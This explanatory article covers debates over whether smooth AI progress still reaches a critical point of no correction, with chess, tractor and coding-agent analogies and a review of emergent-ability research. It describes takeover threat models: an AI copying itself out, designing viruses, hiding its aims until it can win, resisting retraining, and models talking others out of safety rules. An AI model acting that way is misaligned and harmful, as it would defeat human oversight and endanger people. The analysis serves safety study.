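# Sharp critical points in smooth AI progress

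## What does it mean for smooth progress to have a critical point?

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, a critical point is a level of capability, relative to the world's defences, beyond which people can no longer correct an AI system's serious failure. Before that point, a system that misbehaves does some damage, and its developers then retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. A system or group of systems past that point could defeat every such attempt. This definition does not require a sudden jump in what AI can do. Researchers disagree about whether gradual progress would still lead to a critical point, and whether people would be more likely to survive it because progress was gradual.

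Progress is smooth when each improvement is small compared with the total, and smooth progress can be very fast. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. In three days, through many small adjustments, the program went from knowing nothing about Go to playing it better than any person.

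Capability means what an AI system can do when it tries, not what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a computer virus but never write one. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Oversight is how people observe, test, correct or shut down a system. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control that people cannot reverse. An actor that could take over if it tried has a decisive strategic advantage. Much of the literature concerns superintelligence, which MIRI defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The critical point could come before superintelligence if defences were poor enough.

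### How the dispute developed

This question grew out of a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about whether powerful AI would arrive suddenly or gradually. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy ("slow takeoff"), and thought slow takeoff was more likely. He reasoned that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform economic growth and military power.

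Yudkowsky shifted the subject from speed to the number of attempts. The third point of his "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022) was that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently bad failure leaves nobody to learn from it. He allowed that weaker systems could provide plenty of information beforehand. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument to the general public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several reviewers answered that it depends on a sudden jump, whether or not its authors thought so. They included the magazine writer Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), and Jakub Kraus, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky published a long reply, *Irretrievability;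 or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He denied that his argument needs "FOOM", the field's nickname for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence almost at once, and that he had ever held that people can learn nothing from earlier systems.

### Before, After and the threshold argument

Yudkowsky and Soares call the conditions on either side of the critical point Before and After (page 161 of the book). Before, the AI is "not powerful enough to kill us all" and cannot resist attempts to change its goals. After, the superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Both descriptions concern what a system could do. They don't specify how quickly or in how many steps the change happens, or whether the system wants to do harm. A system that could resist retraining but that people could still unplug fits neither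 description exactly.

The critical try is the first use of a system that is past the critical point. A participant in the discussion under *Irretrievability* defined it as an attempt that, simply by being made, will probably rule out any later one, and used the example of an asteroid to distinguish it from a deadline. If people have time to send several missions against the asteroid, they can use the first one's failure to improve the next, so they face only a deadline. If they rely on a shield close to the Earth, which nobody can test until the asteroid arrives, they face a critical try no matter how many years they had to build it.

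The threshold argument, the claim that smooth progress still leads to a critical point and a critical try, then runs as follows.

1. AI capability will go on rising, by large steps or small ones, and will not stop at the human level.
2. Somewhere on that rise AI systems become able to take over if they try, and from there a serious failure rules out a second attempt.
3. The only systems people can test safely are those too weak to take over.
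4. A system that could take over has options that a weaker one lacks, so methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on it.
5. With present methods and understanding, what people learn from the weaker systems will not be enough.

The first four premises imply a critical try whose success depends on an untested generalisation. To conclude that the try will end in disaster, the argument also needs the fifth premise, a judgement about how hard alignment is and how good the field is at it. Premise 1 depends on people continuing to build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent this through a treaty that, as Kraus describes it, would shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

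Premise 4 is the least familiar of the five, and Yudkowsky explains it with an analogy to lending money. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they can be trusted with a billion, even if they do not change in between, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. Similarly, he argues, an AI that reasons correctly knows during a safe test that it could not win.

### Four things that can be smooth or sharp

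Four different things change as AI advances, and any of them can be smooth while another is sharp. The most common objection to the idea of a critical point is that AI progress is continuous, and the record gives that description good support. Barak calls the growth of capabilities "continuous (though exponential!)" and cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, in which the length of tasks that models can complete has roughly quadrupled each year. Collier adds that progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which are regularities linking a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

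| What changes | If the change is smooth | If the change is sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as computing power and data | Developers add resources a little at a time | One developer suddenly trains with a thousand times more |
| Measured capability | Each model handles slightly harder tasks than the last | A model handles tasks its predecessor could not begin |
| Outcome of a contest with people | Each gain in capability wins AI systems a little more control | Attempts at control fail up to some level, then succeed outright |
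| Possibility of correction | Mistakes get steadily more expensive to repair | Mistakes are repairable up to some level and permanent after it |

The evidence from Barak and Collier is about the inputs and the measured capability. It is of little help in predicting who would win a contest or whether the loser could recover.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the forested Ardennes because they estimated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to get into position. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes quickly enough to win. Its strength and movement were continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France was still defeated and had no chance to go back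 and extend the line.

The example shows that a continuous process can have an abrupt and permanent result, but not that a single attempt usually fails. As a reader remarked in the discussion of the post, both sides in a war get only one shot, and the German plan of 1940 was a single shot that worked. The pessimism has to come from premise 5.

The term "critical point" also tends to blur the difference between losing a contest and losing the ability to correct mistakes. A company that loses to an intruder can still restore its files. People can lose the ability to correct mistakes even when they have no adversary. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the lander's antenna, and the engineers were never able to send another.

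### Why no test score marks the point

The critical point depends on the defences as much as on the AI. Let C(t) be the capability of AI systems at time t, and D(t) the capability they would need to overcome the defences in place at that time. The critical point is the first time C(t) reaches D(t). Both curves can be smooth. If D rises as fast as C, AI may never reach the point. If D falls, for instance because existing systems have been connected to more of the infrastructure people depend on, AI could reach it without anyone training a new model.

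The book's own story about an AI named Sable illustrates this dependence on defences. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes: AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap monitoring programs could read what the AI writes. Whether Sable succeeds might therefore depend on how careful the world is, even if its test scores stay the same. Similarly, Barak expects AI to match the top hacker of 2025, then the top hacking team and later the best nation state of that year, but by then the people it would have to beat will have AI assistance too.

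C and D are simplifications, too, since neither is a single number. Barak notes that the skills of AI systems do not line up with those of people, and expects different skills to pass the human level at different times. A takeover would need several of them together. The International AI Safety Report 2026 links loss of control to abilities that include evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A model that leads every mathematics benchmark could therefore still be far from the critical point, while one with a middling average but exceptional skill at breaking into computers might be nearer. Developers may sensibly treat a test score as a warning sign and attach rules to it, but the score that marks the critical point will change as defences change.

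### Which premises gradualists deny

The gradualist reply is that smooth progress gives people enough time, evidence and AI help to avoid or survive a critical point. Its defenders rarely dispute premise 1. Barak, for example, agrees that AI will ultimately far surpass the human abilities of 2025 in fields such as cybersecurity. He doubts premise 2, the step from there to takeover, because a society equipped with AI grows stronger over the same period. But he grants that if AI models were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could cause damage on the scale of extinction.

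William MacAskill, a philosopher, disputes the picture of humans facing a superintelligence alone, which gives premises 3 and 4 much of their force. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a compilation of reviewers' objections, he describes a chain in which people first align or control an AI slightly below the human level, then work with that AI to align the next one, and so on upwards, so that nobody at any stage has to generalise across a wide gap. Barak's own objection to premise 4 is that dangerous tendencies would appear as AI improves, in failures of growing size. For them to stay hidden, AI systems would have to be perfect at hiding their aims while still imperfect at everything else. If disaster came, he thinks, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Kraus says only that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown why there should be a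 clean break between the AI that people can safely study and the AI that they cannot.

Collier focuses on premise 5. She argues that without a radical discontinuity, it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that attempts to prevent it must fail. She reports that Yudkowsky told her his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

Two well-known gradualists accept that there is a critical try. In a 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", which readers of *Irretrievability* quote, Christiano agreed that we have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. MacAskill accepts that present work may turn out to be insufficient, but asks how anyone can be so confident that it will, given the help that near-human AI could provide. He doesn't assume that change will be slow or that AI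 will be safe by default. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at current rates, and he recalled having put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%.

The two camps therefore agree more on the logic than the tone of their exchanges suggests. One participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability* argued that the disagreement must be about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, and found nothing in the post that could determine the amount. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Yudkowsky has always asked whether people will learn enough before the critical try, not whether they will learn anything.

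## How can steady improvement produce an abrupt change in outcome?

Steady improvement can produce an abrupt change when the outcome depends on a comparison or a minimum. A chess program that gets a little better every year eventually beats players it used to lose to. Farmers keep their horses while tractors get cheaper and better, and then buy a tractor. An AI system that needs four abilities to carry out a plan cannot do it with three. These changes differ in how long they take and in what people can do to delay them, so it matters which one an AI takeover would resemble.

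### Winning a contest

Chess has some of the best records of machines overtaking people. Chess organisations measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings expect 50%. An advantage of 100 points raises that to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. On a graph, E makes an S-curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A program that is 600 points behind its opponent and gains 50 raises its expected score from 3% to 4%. If it gains the same 50 points when the two are level, its expected score goes from 50% to 57%.

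To score 90%, a player needs an advantage of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 Elo points. A player who scores 10% is behind by the same amount. A program therefore must gain about 763 points to go from 10% to 90% against the same opponent, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year.

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a faster timetable in an essay comparing AI with engines and chess programs. He wrote that chess programs gained 50 rating points a year for forty years, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later. These figures are inconsistent, because a gain of 500 points over ten years would only take the grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19%.

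Draws do not explain the difference, because counting only wins makes the reversal take longer. Someone who wins 90% of games scores at least 90%, and more if any of the remaining games are draws.

Uneven progress explains part of the abrupt change. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs by having them play one another. Its top rating rose from 2460 at the end of 1998 to 3238 at the end of 2008, or 78 points a year, compared with an average of 54 from 1984 to 2020. More than a third of that gain came in 2008 alone. *Historic trends in chess AI*, part of the research group AI Impacts' study of sudden technological progress, attributes the 2008 jump partly to new hardware. The association's leading programs had run on the same kind of processor since 2001, so the new ratings probably reflected several years of hardware improvement at once. Progress was otherwise very regular,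 and AI Impacts found no jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of ordinary improvement.

The timetable also depends on the program's opponent. In 2006 the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Against a player with that rating, the best program on the Swedish list would have had an expected score of about 10% in 1998 and 90% in 2008. Against a grandmaster rated 2550, the same change took from 1992 to 2007. Jones's figure of ten years is therefore about right for the best player in the world but too short for an ordinary grandmaster.

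His starting date is too late for either of them. The best program at the end of 2000 had a rating of 2607. To score 90% against it, a player would have needed a rating of about 2990, and no human has ever been rated above 2882. In July 2000, the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against grandmasters in Dortmund.

Chess programs improved for several decades before strong players had reason to worry. Kasparov, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2010, described his reign as "the critical years in which computers challenged, then surpassed, human chess players". In the Harvard Cup, a series of contests between human and computer teams, the humans took 84% of the points in 1989, 72% in 1992 and 65% in 1995. In Bilbao in 2004, three leading players took only 29% against three programs. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November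 2005. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human.

The speed of the change depends on how much luck affects the outcome, as well as on the rate of improvement. Suppose two players play a match of 25 games instead of a single game, with no draws. A player who wins 63% of single games then wins about 90% of matches, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. A program needs to gain only about 180 points to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning the match, which takes three and a half years at the same steady 50 points a year. A slight advantage could similarly decide a struggle for control if it consisted of many small engagements whose results added up, but if the outcome depended on one or two lucky breaks, there would be a long period in which either side might win.

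### Replacing horses with engines

Jones's main example was the horse. He wrote that engineers improved steam engines for two centuries after 1700, and that for most of that time horses were unaffected. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. He concluded that engines had improved steadily but had become equivalent to horses suddenly.

There was indeed a long delay, as the number of American horses and mules was still rising in 1915, when it reached 26.5 million. But the combined counts of horses and mules in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) show that they disappeared much more slowly than Jones says.

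| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Change over ten years (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 | +2.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +1.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −6.3 |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −5.0 |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −6.3 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | −4.5 |

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, but a fall of nearly 90% took 45 years, from 1915 to 1960. After 1920 the decline was nearly constant, at roughly five or six million animals a decade. It seems to accelerate when expressed in percentages, because a steady loss takes a growing share of a shrinking total. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, puts the decline at 44% in the twenty years to 1940, 46% in the next ten and 57% in the eight after that.

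The change took decades because farms and tasks differed. Early tractors could not drive between rows of growing corn without crushing the crop, and a design versatile enough to replace every horse on a corn farm arrived only in the 1930s. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, by Olmstead and Rhode, describes a long intermediate stage in which farmers used both horses and tractors, largely because of the early machines' limits. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026), a farming news outlet. Still, 17% of farms in 1954 had horses or mules and no tractor. According to Csorba, a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor and its implements without also doing paid work for neighbours.

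In a replacement like this, each user has a break-even point, and how long the change takes depends on how far apart those points are. Suppose the cost of working an acre by tractor falls by 4% a year. If the last farm to switch breaks even at half the cost the first one did, the change takes about 17 years. If all the farms break even within 10% of one another, it takes less than three years, even though the tractor improves at the same rate.

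Counting horses also understates how much of their work had already disappeared. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Someone who judged the importance of horses by their number would have noticed the change late. The same could happen with AI if people measured human control by the number of staff who formally approve decisions rather than by how often those staff change them.

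Software can spread faster than tractors because a company can give every user the new version on the same day. Jones described an example from his own job, where he used to answer questions from new colleagues. One December, they had begun to ask AI models some of those questions instead. Six months later, he was getting 80% fewer questions than he used to.

### When coding agents became worth using

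A contributor to an online AI safety forum argued in 2026 that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, had changed in the same way. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, these agents were somewhat useful, but their mistakes tended to pile up and experienced developers worked no faster with them. By the release of Opus 4.5 in November, they were transforming the profession. The contributor attributed this to repeated improvement on earlier versions rather than a new paradigm, and concluded that coding skill had risen gradually until it passed a threshold of reliability.

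Steady improvement in an AI agent can abruptly change whether a developer should use it. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20. If the agent fails, the developer spends 40 minutes undoing the damage and then 60 doing the job by hand. With a success rate of p, the expected time is 20 + 100 × (1 − p) minutes. Using the agent adds ten minutes on average at a 50% success rate and saves ten at 70%. The expected time falls in a straight line as the success rate rises, but the agent becomes the faster choice only when the rate passes 60%. Many developers with similar task times would reach that point within months of one another.

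These numbers are invented, and the forum post does not measure the change either. "Somewhat useful" and "revolutionary" describe how people felt about the tools. Developers with harder tasks or stricter checking requirements would have reached their break-even points later. The case is still a persuasive example of a threshold, because many people can remember changing their own habits. It is a weaker guide to takeover, because developers chose to use the agents and could stop, and nobody had to be defeated for the change to happen.

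### Completing a set of abilities

The forum contributor defended Yudkowsky and Soares's story about the AI Sable against critics, including MacAskill, who had objected that Sable seems to gain its dangerous abilities suddenly and with little warning. The contributor replied that a takeover might need several abilities at once: copying itself out of its developer's computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. Each could improve gradually, but the AI would become dangerous only when it acquired the last one.

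If a plan requires every ability in a set, the date on which it becomes possible is the latest of the dates on which the separate abilities become good enough. Suppose that three of them reach that level in 2027, 2028 and 2028, and the fourth in 2032. Nothing happens for several years, and then one ordinary improvement makes the whole plan possible. By then the other three have had at least four more years to develop. (If the plan also has many steps that must all go right in one attempt, the success rates multiply, which makes the change look more abrupt still.)

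The contributor gave several reasons to doubt that it would help much if the abilities arrived at different times, even though people could then study each one before the combination became dangerous. All four abilities seem to depend on general intelligence, and none has to be far beyond the best humans, so they may arrive close together. There may also be other dangerous abilities that nobody is tracking. For example, models have become fairly good at talking other models out of their safety rules, although nobody trained them to do it. An AI that is good at AI research could fix its own weaknesses, and so might gain the other abilities too. It is also unclear what people would do if they learned that a model was superhumanly persuasive.

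Some of these reasons conflict. If the abilities arrive together, people get little warning, but the AI has had no time to become extraordinary at any of them. If one arrives late, people know for years which one is missing. Barak expects different skills to pass the human level at different times, which makes a late arrival more plausible. The contributor treats this as bad news because the other abilities keep growing in the meantime, but it also shows defenders what to block, since a plan that needs all four abilities fails if any one of them is blocked. For example, laboratories could stop an AI that designs viruses brilliantly by refusing to make dangerous genetic sequences.

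This only works if the AI has no substitute for the capability it lacks. An AI that cannot break into a laboratory's computers might persuade an employee to help, and one that cannot make a virus might attack the power supply. If there are several routes, the critical date is when the first one is complete, and defenders have to block something on every route. Nobody knows how many routes to takeover there are or has a reliable list of the capabilities they require, whereas the puzzle comparison assumes a single picture with a fixed number of pieces.

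### Sharp compared with what?

For this subject, it is most useful to call a transition sharp when it is short compared with the time people need to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. The same transition can then be sharp for one institution and slow for another that responds faster.

Suppose an AI system's chance of breaking into a certain kind of computer network rises from 10% to 90% in nine months, along an S-curve like the one in chess. Everyone notices and starts responding the day it reaches 10%. The response times below are illustrative.

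| Who responds | Time needed | AI's chance of success when the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A security team that changes its settings | Two weeks | 12% |
| A company that replaces its equipment | Six months | 68% |
| A legislature that passes and enforces a law | Three years | Over 99.9% |

This change is slow for the security team, which could respond about nineteen times before the chance reaches 90%. The legislature would still be drafting its bill when the change was over. The company is in between, and it could gain a lot by noticing earlier. On the same curve, the chance reaches 1% nearly five months before it reaches 10%. If the company began at 1%, its new equipment would be in place when the chance was about 16%. But an ability with a 1% success rate appears on average once in a hundred attempts, so measuring it takes hundreds of attempts.

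By this standard the decline of the horse was slow for everyone, since fifteen three-year legislative processes would fit between 1915 and 1960. The reversal in chess took long enough for three or more of these processes. Tom Davidson, who has modelled how fast AI might spread through the economy, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of it. That is enough time for one law, if legislators start at once and get it right. The change in coding agents took nine months, which is too short to pass even one.

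Even institutions that only describe AI have struggled to keep up with it. The International AI Safety Report published its first edition in January 2025 and an interim update in October. Its team explained that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's interview with Yoshua Bengio. Claude 3.7 came out the month after the first edition and Opus 4.5 the month after the update, so a reader who relied on the two documents would have missed both the start and the end of the change.

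The range from 10% to 90% overstates how much time people have to respond to a failure that nobody can reverse. A security team that responds when the chance of an ordinary break-in is 12% has done well, because it can clean up after the break-ins that succeed. But few people would accept a 12% chance of takeover. They would have to act between the first clear warning and the point where the risk reaches the most they will accept, and that period may be much shorter than the whole transition.

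### Is a takeover like a game of chess?

The forum contributor compared an AI's ability to outwit humanity to a chess rating. They argued that if an AI gained one IQ point a day, people should expect a fairly sudden shift from an AI that sometimes outwits them to one that reliably does. That would follow if a takeover were a contest that one of two sides wins completely, but the chess formula does not show that a takeover is such a contest.

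The steepness of the chess curve is known from enormous numbers of recorded games, in which players with a 200-point rating advantage score about three-quarters of the points. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems attempting to take over, so nobody knows whether going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success would take a month of AI progress or ten years.

Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with nearly all the world's money, weapons and legal authority. A large enough head start can make up for a great difference in skill. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1, with Komodo starting each game without one of its knights. The best programs then had ratings more than 600 points above the highest any human has reached. How long people's advantage lasts depends on how much of it they hand over and on whether the defenders also improve.

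A struggle over control might have more than two sides, and it might not end with one side holding everything. Several AI systems could have different goals, and some could help people against the others. An AI might gain control of a company or a region and then lose it again. If control changed hands a little at a time, the outcome would change as gradually as the capabilities behind it. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave her own view that the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely than a takeover with one.

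Chess may be too reassuring an example, because programs played in public throughout the years when they were losing, and people could see the results change from one tournament to the next. Yudkowsky expects that an AI could tell when it would lose, and such an AI might not try until it was strong enough. People would then have no record of losses from the lower part of the S-curve to help them work out how near the middle was.

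## Are sudden jumps in AI abilities real or an effect of measurement?

Some jumps are real, and others result from how researchers score the models. Several well-known jumps in language models' abilities become gradual when partly correct answers earn partial credit. Others still appear under the finer scores that researchers have tried, though many of these look less dramatic than first reported. Performance may stay at chance for a long time and then improve gradually, or an ability may appear suddenly but at different times in different training runs.

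The chess programs and tractors discussed earlier improved steadily, and only the outcomes changed abruptly. Safety researchers took an interest in the dispute over whether capability itself can jump because, if it can, a dangerous ability might appear without a weaker version first to serve as a warning.

### The first reports of emergent abilities

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit). Developers track its training by its loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which performance did not improve this smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models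 lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

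Another example was Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google then built PaLM, a larger model with the same general design and 540 billion parameters. It scored well above chance, so GPT-3's failure was due to its size rather than its design.

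Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring method might explain some of the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, they found that small models were already giving the right answers higher probability while their scores were still near chance. They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get several parts of an answer right.

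### How a pass/fail score creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers had produced the jumps themselves by choosing harsh scores. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

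accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

A partial-credit score that counts wrong tokens gives about L × (1 − p) instead, which falls linearly as p rises. For a 20-token answer, the two scores compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

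Raising the accuracy on each part of an answer from 0.5 to 0.7 removes four mistakes per answer but hardly changes the pass/fail score. The score rises from 12% to 67% when accuracy goes from 0.9 to 0.98, although this removes fewer than two mistakes.

Model size affects accuracy through the loss. On a single token the loss is −ln p, so p is e^(−loss) and the accuracy on the whole answer is e^(−L × loss). Suppose that each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, starting from a model with p = 0.5. The accuracies of six successive models are then 0.0001%, 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. Accuracy rises steeply, but over five tenfold increases in parameters. The rise looks like a jump mainly when researchers have few models to compare. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

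Small tests also make progress look more sudden than it is. A model with p = 0.7 gets about one answer in 1,250 fully right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Researchers may then record the ability as absent even though the model occasionally succeeds.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are not really independent. If a model that gets one digit right is more likely to get the others right, it will produce more perfect answers than p^L implies. They argued that the approximation was still good enough to reproduce the shape of the published curves.

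### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under pass/fail scoring, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. Under pass/fail scoring with many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly in line with p^L.

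On BIG-Bench, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the second metric with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

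They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained simple networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten digits when they gave credit only if a network recognised several in a row.

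These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, saying that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones.

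Berti and colleagues criticise replacement scores such as edit distance. If a model answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724, edit distance treats this as nearly right because only one digit is wrong. Most people who needed the sum would consider it badly wrong, because it is out by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also object to the BIG-Bench test for jumps, which divides a model family's total gain by its typical gain from one size to the next and requires a result above 100 to count as a jump. A family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, because the total gain is 85 points and the typical step is 10.

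Some of the survey's counterexamples are weaker than they look. It cites a jump in French-to-English translation as evidence that jumps also appear on continuous measures, but the measure was BLEU, which counts runs of words that match a reference translation. Standard BLEU gives a sentence zero if no run of four words matches. Schaeffer and colleagues list BLEU among the scores that can create jumps, so this jump could be an effect of measurement.

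### Abilities that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

The most detailed early reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They suspected that models should not be compared by size, since well-trained small models had begun to beat larger ones. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

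Du and colleagues therefore trained more than 30 of their own models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same basic design. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions, to plot scores against loss throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

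Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 test sets, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, all three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on these four, because they had not trained for long enough.

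To test whether the scoring method produced the turning point, Du and colleagues retested MMLU and C-Eval using the probability each model gave to the right option, and using the Brier score. The turning point stayed in the same place. They also explained why the Brier score can hide a turning point. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% has 0.75. Lower is better, so going from the first model to the second looks like great progress, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability. Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and concluded that only the largest model had beaten chance, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

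This is good evidence that a finer score does not always reveal earlier progress. It does not show a leap from nothing to mastery, because the scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 and then climb gradually. The value 2.2 applies only to these models, since loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. The continuous scores also covered only the two exams. On the word problems, Du and colleagues marked just the final answer, the kind of scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues had warned about.

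Later work has also weakened the evidence for a link between loss and ability. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and others in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

### The same training recipe can succeed or fail

In 2025 a different explanation, luck in training, shifted the debate. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting values and the order of its training data. Most earlier graphs used one training run for each model size, so nobody could tell how much of a jump was due to luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition using 200 seeds for each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

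At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well on the longer numbers and others failing. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually.

This can mislead a developer who trains only one model per size. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer with one run at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, which could come at any of four places. Most developers who didn't see a clean switch would see a model succeed and a larger one fail. If the developers pooled enough runs, they would find that the success rate rises steadily with size.

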